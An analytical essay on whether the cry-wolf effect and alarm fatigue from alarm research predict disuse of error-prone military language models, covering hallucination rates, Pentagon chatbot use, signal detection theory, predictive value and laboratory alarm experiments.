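# The cry-wolf effect and alarm fatigue as precedents for disuse of military language models

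## What the cry-wolf effect is and why it is applied to military language models

Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes invent facts. A staff officer who catches one doing so may stop consulting it, even on questions where it would have helped. A similar response to alarms has been known for longer and is much better documented. When a smoke detector or cockpit warning keeps going off with no danger present, people respond more slowly or stop responding. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, after the fable of the shepherd boy who raised so many false alarms that his neighbours ignored him when the wolf came. How well the effect predicts soldiers' use of language models depends on what the alarm research found and on how closely a chatbot resembles an alarm.

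Armed forces have already encountered serious errors from language models. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces planned to intercept the ship. According to the extracts from CNN's story in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), military planes were in the air before officials examined the report more closely and found that an analyst at special operations command had prepared it with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The problem up to that point was too much trust. The cry-wolf effect concerns how the analyst, and the officers who nearly ordered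 the boarding, respond to the next chatbot output they receive.

### The cry-wolf effect and alarm fatigue

The cry-wolf effect is a weaker or slower response to warnings because earlier ones were false alarms, given when the danger was absent. Experimenters measure it as a drop in the share of alarms that people act on, or a rise in the time they take to act. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote a book about it, *Cry Wolf* (1984), in which he called it the "false alarm effect". One chapter covers attempts to restore a warning system's credibility by explaining what had caused its false alarms. This remedy makes sense only if listeners are acting on a belief, a rough estimate they have learned of how often the alarm is right.

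A 2023 fire that killed five people at Loafers Lodge, a hostel in Wellington, New Zealand, illustrates the cry-wolf effect. A survivor said the smoke alarm had been going off two or three times a week, so residents did not at first realise that this time there was a fire.

Alarm fatigue is a weaker response to alarms because there are so many of them, whether they are false or merely unimportant. It comes partly from load, since a person with more alarms than time to answer them has to ignore some, and partly from habituation, the fading of a reaction to a repeated stimulus. Before two Washington Metro trains collided in 2009, the train control system had been sending dispatchers about 8,000 alerts a week about track circuits, and the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that this volume would have thoroughly desensitised them. Alarm fatigue doesn't require a belief that the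 alarms are false, so a nurse can stop noticing beeps even while knowing that nearly all of them are technically correct.

The cry-wolf effect and alarm fatigue often occur together, because an alarm system that is usually wrong also tends to go off often. For language models, it matters which one is causing the disuse. An officer who asks a chatbot four questions a day is unlikely to become fatigued by so few answers, but four invented references in a week could be enough to convince the officer that the chatbot is unreliable. Software that sends hundreds of machine-made target nominations to a small cell could cause fatigue even if most of the nominations were sound.

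### Misuse, disuse and justified neglect

In the 1997 paper *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is when operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who must work with it, which can lead to both misuse and disuse.

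Parasuraman and Riley also held that false alarms are a common cause of disuse. They blamed much of this on design, because whoever sets an alarm's threshold often ignores the base rate, meaning how often the danger is present. This claim is the main link between the alarm literature and the worry about language models. However, Parasuraman and Riley were writing about machines that detect a condition and signal it, which is a narrower class than machines that give advice.

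Disuse here means neglecting a system that would have helped. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of the research, Lee and See explain this in terms of calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. They call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust and trust that falls short of it distrust. A person who ignores a worthless system is well calibrated, so this should not count as disuse.

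Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, describe a week-long US Army War College war game in May 2025 in which planners used Donovan, a Scale AI system built on language models. Donovan produced guesses for movement times instead of calculating them, and its lack of geospatial reasoning made its movement tables even less reliable. Planners would be sensible to stop asking Donovan for movement tables, but they might lose something useful if they also stopped using it to condense long documents, assuming it did that job well. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between the different functions of one system. This matters a great deal for language models because they do so many different jobs. A bad experience with one job gives a user reason to stop using the whole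 system only if the user does not distinguish between them.

### Hallucination and how often it happens

A hallucination is a plausible but false or invented statement from a language model. The model writes by predicting which words are likely to follow, based on its training and any text the user has supplied. It produces real and invented unit designations in the same way and in the same confident tone, so a reader can't tell them apart from the wording. Unless the model or its user looks the matter up, nothing checks the sentence against a record. Anthropic tests for two kinds of hallucination, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's own test report on its Claude Mythos Preview model. Factual hallucinations are false claims about the world, and input hallucinations are false claims about the material given to the model. An intelligence analyst could encounter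 both, since the model might invent a property of a piece of equipment or a paragraph in a cable it was asked to summarise.

There is no single hallucination rate. It varies with the question, whether the model can search for sources, and how readily it declines to answer when uncertain. Rates have mostly fallen. OpenAI's figures, which the blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) relays from the news site Mashable, put the average at 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and lower still for GPT-5.2 with web browsing. That is a fall of about a third across three versions, all now at least a year old. In June 2026 Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6.

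Progress since then has not been uniform. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer closed-book questions, which a model must answer from memory, less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower. A user of the newer model would therefore see more wrong answers. This complicates a theory about how people react to the errors they catch, because the number of errors a user sees depends partly on how willing the developer has made the model to guess.

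Much higher figures circulate in the military debate. In August, the policy analysts Kane and Chaudhry (2026) wrote in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that leading models hallucinated on 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions in a test called HalluLens. When asked about things that do not exist, the models made up an answer up to 94 percent of the time. Kane and Chaudhry do not name the models. HalluLens dates from 2025, so the range probably describes models from that year or earlier and should not be used to judge the best systems of December 2026.

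Figures for older models may still fit some military users better than figures for new ones, because classified networks have not always carried the newest models. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) record in *AI Command and Staff* that Donovan was running on GPT-4o, then more than a year old, during a War College game in July 2025. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for adopting frontier models within 30 days of release, which should shorten this delay if the department meets that target.

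### What military staffs use the models for

Much of the military's use of language models is for ordinary office work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform for commercial models, had more than 2 million users in one week of September 2026 (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). By August, users had put about 11 million documents through it and built 100,000 custom agents, small assistants set up for a particular task (CNAS, *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era*, 2026). DefenseScoop reported in 2026 that the Army is training its doctrine writers to apply approved AI tools to their work immediately. Planners use the models too. Students at the Marine Command and Staff College could use a language model in four of the five planning exercises of the 2024–2025 academic year, according to a teacher and a graduate of the college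 writing in the online magazine War on the Rocks.

Closer to combat, language models are used in decision-support systems, software that gives commanders or staffs information, assessments or recommendations. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an illustrative system that combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft and weapons already on station, and the system warns that the available munition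 has a larger blast radius.

Disuse in such a setting can be partial, with the system still switched on. The analyst might use the ranked list but work out the strike options by hand, or read the sources but skip the confidence levels.

### The argument by analogy

Kane and Chaudhry come close to predicting disuse. They argue that the 30-day deadline leaves no time to find out how a model fails, that operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and that distrusted systems "get bypassed in the field". They offer no evidence for the bypassing, and the two cases they describe are instead examples of misuse. Patriot air defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003, with crews conditioned to trust the system, and human reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds checking each recommendation from an Israeli targeting system called Lavender. The mechanism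 they propose also differs a little from the cry-wolf effect, because the distrust comes from not knowing how a model fails rather than from a run of false outputs. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, the deadline looks more like abuse that might lead to disuse.

Few writers on military language models, if any, compare them with alarms explicitly. Kane and Chaudhry do not. Most of the policy writing is about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can present wrong information confidently, fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept bad recommendations. Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry about over-trust and the loss of skills. Wilcox and Pfaff do warn against underuse, but they have in mind an army that only speeds up its old procedures, much as armies once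 tied tanks to the walking pace of infantry. The cry-wolf argument therefore has to be put together from its parts. It needs four premises:

1. Users who catch a system in errors trust it less.
2. Users who trust a system less use it less.
3. Language models are like alarms in the respects that produce the cry-wolf effect.
4. The users would have done better with the system than without it.

The cry-wolf effect depends on users noticing a model's errors, because a fabrication they miss gives them no reason to become wary. Kane and Chaudhry themselves say that the Pentagon lacks operators trained to catch a fluent model's fabrications. If they are right, many users will miss the errors that are supposed to put them off. Noticing an error also does not always reduce deference. In the July 2025 game that Wilcox and Metcalf describe, Donovan proposed a plan that ignored limits on resources. After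 thirty minutes of play, the team realised that the plan was flawed, but one member still defended it: "The machine said it was okay." This is one player's remark, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, but it is the opposite of what the cry-wolf argument predicts.

Lee and See write that trust guides reliance on automation but does not fully determine it. People leave a trusted system alone when they have no time to engage it, or when engaging it takes more effort than it saves. By the same reasoning, an officer with a deadline may keep using a system he or she distrusts. Orders also matter, since an Army doctrine writer whose directorate wants AI tools in use immediately is less free to stop using them than a private customer. The War College found Donovan lacking in May 2025 and was using it in another game by July. But testing such systems is part of the college's job,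 so its continued use of Donovan is a poor guide to what an ordinary staff would do.

Applying any of the alarm evidence to military language models assumes that the models are like alarms. An alarm interrupts people to report one kind of danger, while a chatbot answers when someone asks, on almost any subject. If that difference changes how people learn from errors, even very strong findings about alarms will apply only in part to chatbots.

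Whether the neglected system would have helped depends on what the user had instead. In 2024 evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps, which Kane and Chaudhry cite, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. Those figures are two years old and concern recognising objects, not writing text, but they show how a neglected system might not have helped. An analyst with time to study the image would have lost no accuracy by ignoring Maven, though a cell with a thousand images and no analyst to spare could have been worse off without it.

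## Why false alarms lower response: the theory

Distinguishing disuse of an alarm from justified neglect requires some probability theory, which also explains why even a very good alarm can be wrong most of the time.

### Signal, noise and the threshold

Signal detection theory describes how a person or a machine decides whether something is there when the evidence is unclear. Psychologists first used it to study the limits of the senses. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) sets out the simplest version, in which a single number sums up the evidence on each occasion. For a radar that guards a military base against drones, that number could be the strength of the echo. Echoes are mostly weak when only birds are present, which the theory calls noise, and mostly strong when a drone is approaching, which it calls a signal. A graph of how often each strength occurs has one hump for birds and another,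 further to the right, for drones. The humps overlap because a dense flock can return a stronger echo than a small drone.

The alarm sounds whenever the echo is stronger than a set level, called the threshold or criterion. This gives four possible outcomes. A drone that sets off the alarm is a hit, and a drone that doesn't is a miss. A flock that sets it off is a false alarm, and a flock that doesn't is a correct rejection. Zhou (2026) points out in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* that no detector is perfect, because the two humps inevitably overlap.

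How well a detector can do depends on how far apart the humps are. The usual measure is sensitivity, written d′, which is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how wide a hump is). It follows from the hit rate H, the share of attacks that set off the alarm, and the false alarm rate F, the share of harmless occasions that do:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

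Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. If both humps are bell curves of the same width, a sensor that catches 95% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 5% of harmless occasions has a d′ of about 3.3, which is good. Zhou's simulated baggage scanners, which judged 70%, 80% and 90% of bags correctly, had d′ values of 1.05, 1.68 and 2.56.

Moving the threshold doesn't change d′. It only exchanges one kind of error for the other. To catch 99% of attacks with the same radar, the designer has to accept false alarms on 17% of harmless occasions. Catching 99.9% raises that figure to 42%. (A language model has a rough counterpart to the threshold in how readily it declines to answer.)

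Designers usually accept the false alarms because a missed attack can kill people, while a false alarm wastes a few minutes, at least the first time. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, call this the fail-safe approach and blame it for the large number of false alarms in almost all safety-related workplaces. A designer who wants early warnings as well as few misses has to accept even more false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*, discuss a proposed cockpit alert that would predict conflicts between aircraft earlier than the existing emergency system. The further ahead it predicts, the less certain the aircraft's paths are, so its sensitivity falls.

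### Predictive value

Someone in the base's control room who hears the alarm wants to know whether it is real. The chance that it is real is the alarm's predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, not its hit rate or false alarm rate. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, assume that operators, the people who work with an alarm, can learn its predictive value more or less accurately from experience, but not its hit rate or false alarm rate.

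Predictive value also depends on the base rate b, the share of occasions that are attacks. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the three numbers:

predictive value = (H × b) / (H × b + F × (1 − b))

The numerator is how often a true alarm occurs, and the denominator is how often any alarm occurs. Suppose the 95% sensor is used on 10,000 occasions, and 1% of them are attacks. It detects 95 of the 100 attacks and gives 495 false alarms, which is 5% of the 9,900 harmless occasions. Of the 590 alarms, 95 are true, so the predictive value is about 16%. If only 0.1% of occasions are attacks, the predictive value of the same sensor drops to about 2%.

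This table shows what the same sensor does at five different thresholds.

| Attacks caught | Harmless occasions that set off the alarm | Predictive value if 1% of occasions are attacks | Predictive value if 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 42% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 17% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 95% | 5% | 16% | 2% |
| 83% | 1% | 46% | 8% |
| 58% | 0.1% | 85% | 37% |

When attacks occur on 0.1% of occasions, fewer than half of the alarms in any row are correct, and the best row misses more than four attacks in ten. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) applied this analysis to cars. Because collisions are rare, most warnings will be false even if the system has a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate.

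The term "false alarm rate" causes confusion because some writers use it for the share of warnings that turn out false. The 95% sensor has a false alarm rate of 5% by the definition used above, but 84% by this other one. A manufacturer could therefore advertise a false alarm rate of 5% for a sensor even though 84% of the warnings its operators receive are false.

Base rates also affect how laboratory results carry over to the field. In Zhou's simulation, 30% of the bags contained a forbidden item. At that rate, the scanner that was right 90% of the time would produce 27 true alarms and 7 false ones per 100 bags. If one bag in 100 contained a forbidden item, the same scanner would give about 11 false alarms for every true one.

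Even operators who learn accurately from experience can, by chance, reach different views of how reliable an alarm is. With a predictive value of 16%, about one operator in six will find that none of the first ten alarms is real. At 2%, about two in five will find no real alarm in the first fifty. An operator who then stops investigating alarms may never collect the evidence that would correct a mistaken first impression.

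### When responding pays

A low predictive value isn't enough to make an alarm worthless. Let C be the cost of responding and L the loss that a response averts if the danger is real. Responding pays on average when

predictive value × L > C

The loss has to be more than about six times the cost at 16%, and more than about 54 times the cost at 2% (1.87% before rounding).

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, applied this rule to the fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, responding to a cry costs $60. A wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. The ratio of cost to loss is 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and the villagers should respond even if up to 90% of his cries are false. In the story they stop responding after two or three false alarms. On these figures, their neglect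 was disuse, and the boy's mistake was to overestimate how rational they were. This reading assumes that the boy was honestly reporting a risk. If he was shouting for fun, his cries carried no information about wolves, and ignoring them was reasonable.

The rule can separate disuse from justified neglect. Suppose acting on an alert takes an analyst an hour, and the event it warns of would waste an eight-hour day. Acting saves time on average if more than one alert in eight is true, so the analyst should act at a predictive value of 16% but not at 2%. Counts of ignored alarms can't show disuse by themselves, because an observer would also need to know the base rate and the stakes.

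The same alarm can be worth responding to for one person and not for another. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, illustrate this with a simple game in which players face a possible loss of 100 tokens and can pay to avoid it. Players whose protection costs 25 tokens should buy it whenever the chance of loss is above 25%, while those whose protection costs 75 should buy it only when the chance is above 75%. An alarm with a single threshold can't suit both groups. Roulston and Smith argue that any yes-or-no warning contains a hidden assumption about its users' costs and losses, and that forecasters can avoid this by giving a probability and leaving the decision to the user.

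The operator can often check an alert before deciding whether to respond. Checking usually takes time from other work, but it can take much less than a full response. In the analyst's case at 2%, acting on the alert without checking would be wasteful, but a conclusive check would be worth making if it took less than about eight minutes. Ignoring an alert can therefore be disuse even when acting on it unchecked would also have been a mistake.

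If people respond less as false alarms mount, the best warning threshold changes. When response doesn't depend on the threshold, the best policy is to warn whenever the probability of danger exceeds C/L, which for a cheap precaution against a disaster means warning at very low probabilities. Roulston and Smith modeled the case where response does depend on the threshold. Their simplest model assumes that the share of people who act on a warning equals the threshold probability, and that all forecast probabilities are equally common. When acting costs very little relative to the loss, the best threshold in this model is 1/√3, or about 58%. That is close to the 60% that the UK Met Office was then using for early warnings of severe weather.

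The benefit of a higher threshold varies a lot. When protective action cost one hundredth of the potential loss, a higher threshold cut total expected costs by more than half if confident forecasts were common and users were only mildly intolerant of false alarms. For rare events and very intolerant users, the saving was under 5%, because those users acted only on near-certain warnings, which were very rare. Roulston and Smith assumed the curve that links false alarms to compliance and said that the real one was poorly understood, so the 58% shouldn't be taken as a recommendation. But the model does show how a designer who sets a very low threshold to avoid misses can cause losses, because people may stop responding to the warnings.

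### Compliance and reliance on silence

People can also get information from an alarm's silence. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer (2004) distinguished compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, here called reliance on silence, which is taking no action because the alarm hasn't sounded. Meyer's example is a cockpit light that warns of ice in the carburettor, which can stop an engine. A pilot complies by acting when the light comes on, and relies on silence by not worrying about ice while it is off.

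On Meyer's analysis, a rational operator decides separately how far to comply with alarms and how far to rely on silence. Compliance should depend on the share of alarms that are true. Reliance should depend on the negative predictive value, which is the share of silent occasions that are in fact safe. With the 95% sensor and attacks on 1% of occasions, five out of six alarms are false, but only about one in 1,900 silent occasions involves an attack, so it makes sense for the operator to be sceptical of the alarms and still rely on the silence.

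In the model's simple form, false alarms reduce only compliance, and misses reduce only reliance on silence. The arithmetic nearly matches this. If the sensor's false alarm rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the predictive value of an alarm falls from 16% to 9%, while the risk of an attack when the sensor is silent only rises from one in 1,900 to one in 1,800. If its miss rate doubles from 5% to 10% instead, the predictive value of an alarm only falls from 16% to 15%, but the risk of an attack when the sensor is silent doubles.

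The distinction matters because people who don't rely on silence have to keep looking at the radar picture, and their other work suffers. When a designer lowers the threshold, the simple model predicts that compliance will fall and reliance on silence will rise, so operators should be slower to answer the alarm but better at their other work. Wickens and Colcombe note that a lower threshold also means more interruptions, which could cancel out the gain even if trust works exactly as Meyer's model implies.

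Experiments have not fully supported the simple form of the theory. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) found that false alarms reduced both compliance with alarms and reliance on silence, while misses seemed to reduce only reliance on silence. There are several theoretical reasons why false alarms might reduce both.

One possible explanation is that people may form a single overall impression of a system instead of judging its alarms and its silences separately. This can't be the whole explanation, because misses should then lower compliance as well.

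The asymmetry may arise because false alarms are more salient, or noticeable, than misses. A false alarm makes a noise and wastes someone's time, whereas the operator may not find out about a miss until much later, if at all. The operator's overall impression of the system's errors would then consist mostly of false alarms. If so, the asymmetry should disappear when people learn about every error of both kinds. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, gave people that feedback, and the asymmetry remained. They suggest that people may still attend more closely to occasions when an alert sounds, so a weaker version of the salience explanation could still be true.

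Fear of misses offers a different explanation. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications on the verification of alerts*, consider whether people stop relying on silence more easily than they stop answering alarms, since missing a real danger is usually worse than reacting to a false one. Doubt from any source would then make people reluctant to trust the system's silence. The cost rule shows how large this difference could be. Suppose that an attack does 1,000 times as much harm as taking precautions, with or without an alarm. Answering the alarm is worthwhile as long as more than one alarm in 1,000 is true. The real figure is about one in six, so an operator would have to underestimate the sensor by a factor of about 160 before ignoring the alarm seemed sensible. Relying on silence is worthwhile as long as fewer than one silent occasion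 in 1,000 hides an attack. The real figure is one in 1,900, so an operator who thinks the sensor misses twice as many attacks as it does will already want to keep watch all the time. When the stakes are this high, operators who lose confidence in the system should first start double-checking its silence constantly, and they would go on answering the alarm long after that.

The spread of distrust from alarms to silence may also be partly rational. An operator who hears many false alarms often can't tell whether the threshold is low, which makes silence safer to trust, or the sensor is poor, which makes silence riskier to trust. Unless someone explains which it is, a run of false alarms is some evidence that the sensor is poor, so a careful person might reasonably trust its silence a little less.

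### Probability matching

The cost rule implies that if the stakes are the same each time and the operator knows only that the alarm has sounded, the operator should respond to every alarm or to none. People often respond instead to about the share of alarms they believe to be true, which is called probability matching. Someone who thinks 30% of alarms are real, for example, responds to about 30% of them. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found this pattern in about 90% of their subjects.

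Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, use a choice between two buttons to explain why probability matching is suboptimal. One button wins on 70% of trials and the other on the remaining 30%. Always pressing the better button wins 70% of the time. Matching, which means pressing it on 70% of trials and the other on 30%, wins only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), because the presses are independent of which button wins.

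Suppose there are 100 alarms with a predictive value of 16%, meaning about 16 are real. Each response uses one unit of resources, and responding to a real alarm prevents a loss of ten units. Answering every alarm uses 100 units and prevents losses of about 160, a net gain of about 60 compared with ignoring them all. Someone who matches their response rate to the predictive value answers 16 alarms, chosen more or less at random. Only two or three of these will be real, so the net gain is about 10. If responding to a real alarm prevents a loss of only three units, answering every alarm gives a net loss of about 52 units and matching gives a net loss of about 8, so ignoring them all is best. The result of matching always falls between those of answering every alarm and answering none, so matching can never beat the better of the two.

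This no longer holds if the stakes vary or if the operator has other clues. A guard who answers only 16% of alarms, but picks those that come on clear nights when no birds are flying, may be doing very well. Saldana and colleagues discuss the possibility that matching comes from looking for such clues where there are none. Truly random sequences and fixed odds are rare in everyday life, so searching for patterns usually serves people well. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* (2017) points instead to people's tendency to keep trying both options and to give extra weight to recent results. Some exploration is useful to an operator, because answering an occasional alarm can show whether the system has improved.

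Matching and the cost rule predict different responses to a gradual rise in false alarms. A matcher answers a smaller share of alarms as the predictive value falls, while a rational operator answers all of them until the predictive value drops below C/L and then stops. This difference is easy to see in one person but can disappear in a group average, because people with different costs and losses stop at different points and their average response can decline as smoothly as a matcher's. At very low predictive values even individuals are hard to classify, since a matcher who ignores 98 alarms in 100 looks almost the same as someone who has correctly decided to ignore them all.

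## Laboratory experiments on unreliable alarms

### Matching, ignoring and slowing down

Bliss and colleagues' finding on probability matching comes from an experiment with 138 undergraduates at the University of Central Florida. They gave the students a demanding hand-and-eye task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. Green, yellow or red lights, each with a sound from a civilian cockpit, marked three levels of urgency. About 10% of the students followed an all-or-none strategy instead of matching. Bliss's 1993 doctoral dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*, reports the same number of students, shares of true alarms and split between strategies. The dissertation and the 1995 article almost certainly describe one experiment, so they count as one piece of evidence. Bliss also found that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task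 changed response rates only modestly.

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, measured how quickly people responded to warnings. Participants did a tracking task in the background, and bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and quick responses to warnings. People responded quickly when the predictive value (the share of warnings that were true) was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At middling to low values, their responses were either quick or slow, with few in between. According to Manzey and colleagues, most responses were still quick when 39% of warnings were true, but most were slow at 25%, the lowest value in the experiment.

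Getty and colleagues judged these strategies close to the best possible for the rewards offered. The slow responses were a cry-wolf effect but not disuse, because hurrying to answer a warning that was probably false would have lost more in tracking than it gained. This finding is hard to reconcile with the Florida result, since matching is a poor strategy when people have no other clues. Clear bonuses and penalties may explain some of the difference.

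### When people can check the alarm

In the four experiments most informative about disuse, Manzey and colleagues had a total of 256 students run a simulated chemical plant. About six containers a minute passed a control station, where a red light marked those an automatic system classified as faulty. Students had five seconds to send a container back for rework or let it pass, and meanwhile did sums to keep the plant supplied with chemicals.

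Manzey and colleagues varied only the base rate of faulty containers. In every condition, the system caught 80% of the faulty containers and gave false alarms for 40% of the good ones. When 5% of containers were faulty, 10% of the red lights were correct, and when 81% were faulty, 90% were correct. Each student worked with a single predictive value, which they learned over 100 practice decisions with a buzzer after every mistake. They then saw the exact figures.

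In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. In groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, the average response rates looked like probability matching. When 10% of the alarms were true, for example, students answered about 16% of them in the second half of the session. But of the 35 students in these groups, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, three answered nearly all of them, and 16 answered some and ignored others. Even the students who mixed their responses tended to answer more alarms than matching would predict. When half of the alarms were true, these students answered 66% of them.

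Most of this neglect was justified. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so ignoring every alarm was the best policy whenever fewer than half were true. At a predictive value of 30%, that policy was right 70% of the time. Students in that group who mixed their responses answered 47% of the alarms on average. Because they couldn't tell true alarms from false ones, they would have been right only about 51% of the time. At a predictive value of 50%, answering and ignoring scored equally well, but ignoring left more time for sums. The same policy could be dangerous in a real plant, where a missed fault can do far more harm than a false alarm.

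In the second experiment, 80 other students could press a button to see a heat image of the container, which always showed correctly whether the alarm was true. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do sums. The cry-wolf effect nearly vanished. Of the 32 students whose alarms were true 10% or 30% of the time, none ignored more than 90% of them, and only two ignored more than half. The others checked, even when nine in ten alarms were false.

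Two more experiments, with 60 students each, made checking less attractive. One required two readings for each check, which lengthened it to about 14 seconds. The other kept the eight-second check but added a third task, in which students replaced coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. The table shows the most common response to an alarm in each experiment.

| Share of alarms that were true | No check possible | 8-second check | 14-second check | 8-second check and a third task |
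|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignore | Check | Check | Ignore |
| 30% | Ignore | Check | Check | Check |
| 50% | Act or ignore, about equally | Check | Check | Check |
| 70% | Act | Check | Check | Act |
| 90% | Act | Act | Act | Act |

Nearly doubling the time for a check made little difference, and only three of the 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. The extra task mattered more. When 10% of alarms were true, three of the 12 students given this task ignored more than 90% of their alarms. When 70% were true, students with the extra task mostly acted without checking. Workload therefore made people more willing both to accept a fairly reliable alarm unchecked and to ignore an unreliable one. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, it could encourage both misuse and disuse.

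In the second experiment, checking led the students with the least reliable alarms to make the most accurate decisions. Students were right about 98% of alarms when 10% were true, but only about 87% when 90% were true, because many in the latter group acted without checking. Checking also took time away from sums. Students in the groups with half or fewer true alarms completed about 61, compared with 75 in the first experiment. At the first group's working speed, eight seconds of sums earned roughly one point. Checking an alarm with a 10% chance of being true gained only 0.4 points on average over ignoring it, so these students checked much more than the rewards justified.

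They would also accept a 10% risk of reworking a good container but not a 10% risk of passing a faulty one, although they lost two points for either mistake. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the story about a chemical plant made misses feel worse, or that people forgive themselves more easily for following a machine's cue than for ignoring it. Either tendency would counteract the cry-wolf effect.

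Manzey and colleagues cite a 2003 review of earlier experiments in which Bliss found that at most 12% of participants responded to all alarms or to none when they could check whether the alarms were true, and up to 52% did when they couldn't. The review covered only alarms that were true 50% to 75% of the time. The chemical plant experiments found the same pattern with much less reliable alarms.

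Giving people information to check an alarm is therefore a promising remedy, at least when they have time to use it. This may be the most relevant finding for language models, because a staff officer can often compare a model's answer with a source. But the heat image settled every case in eight seconds, while checking an intelligence claim can take hours and still be inconclusive. Manzey and colleagues do not establish how conclusive a check must be to have the same effect.

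### False alarms compared with misses

Dixon and colleagues tested whether false alarms do more harm than misses. Their 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target under control while they watched a gauge. On half of the 30-second trials, the gauge moved out of its safe range and the student had to press a key. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, so checking it took effort. One group had no alert. The other three had a spoken alert that was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses.

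Both imperfect alerts were right on 60% of the 80 trials. One gave 32 false alarms and missed no failures, while the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Students using the alert with false alarms took an average of 1.91 seconds to respond to a failure. Students using the alert that missed failures took 0.88 seconds, about the same as students with no alert (0.82). The alert with false alarms also made students worse at telling real failures from harmless readings.

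Participants still responded to 93% of the true alarms and went along with only 35% of the false ones, so they must often have read the gauge before answering. The cry-wolf effect here was mainly a delay in responding. That delay would matter a great deal if the alarm warned of an incoming missile, but hardly at all if it flagged an error in a staff paper.

On the joystick task, tracking was worse with false alarms than with misses, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Each group had only eight students, and Dixon and colleagues dropped one for unusually poor tracking. The students with false alarms heard 72 alerts, compared with eight in the group with misses, so some of the harm may have come from interruption, which is closer to alarm fatigue than to the cry-wolf effect.

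Wickens and Colcombe obtained a result more favourable to false alarms. They ran two experiments, each with 12 student pilots, who steered a cursor as a stand-in for flying and watched a cockpit display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. The basic version of the alert was right about 75% of the time in both experiments. For every 80 aircraft, it made ten misses and ten false alarms in the first experiment, and four misses and 16 false alarms in the second, which used a lower threshold.

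With the lower threshold, tracking error fell by about 11%, and pilots were much better at distinguishing conflicts from harmless traffic (d′ rose from 1.89 to 3.38). Meyer's simple model predicts the better tracking, but Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the better detection. The two experiments used different pilots, though with similar experience.

Wickens and Colcombe also concluded that compliance fell, but the evidence for this is thin. Average response times did not differ between the experiments. Pilots who had more false alarms responded about a second more slowly when the flying task was easy, and there was weaker evidence that they slowed when the alert had an intermediate "maybe" level. With the ordinary two-level alert, however, a separate analysis of responses to correct alerts suggested that compliance was higher in the second experiment. There is better support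 for the conclusion that a moderate increase in false alarms can be worth accepting if it prevents misses.

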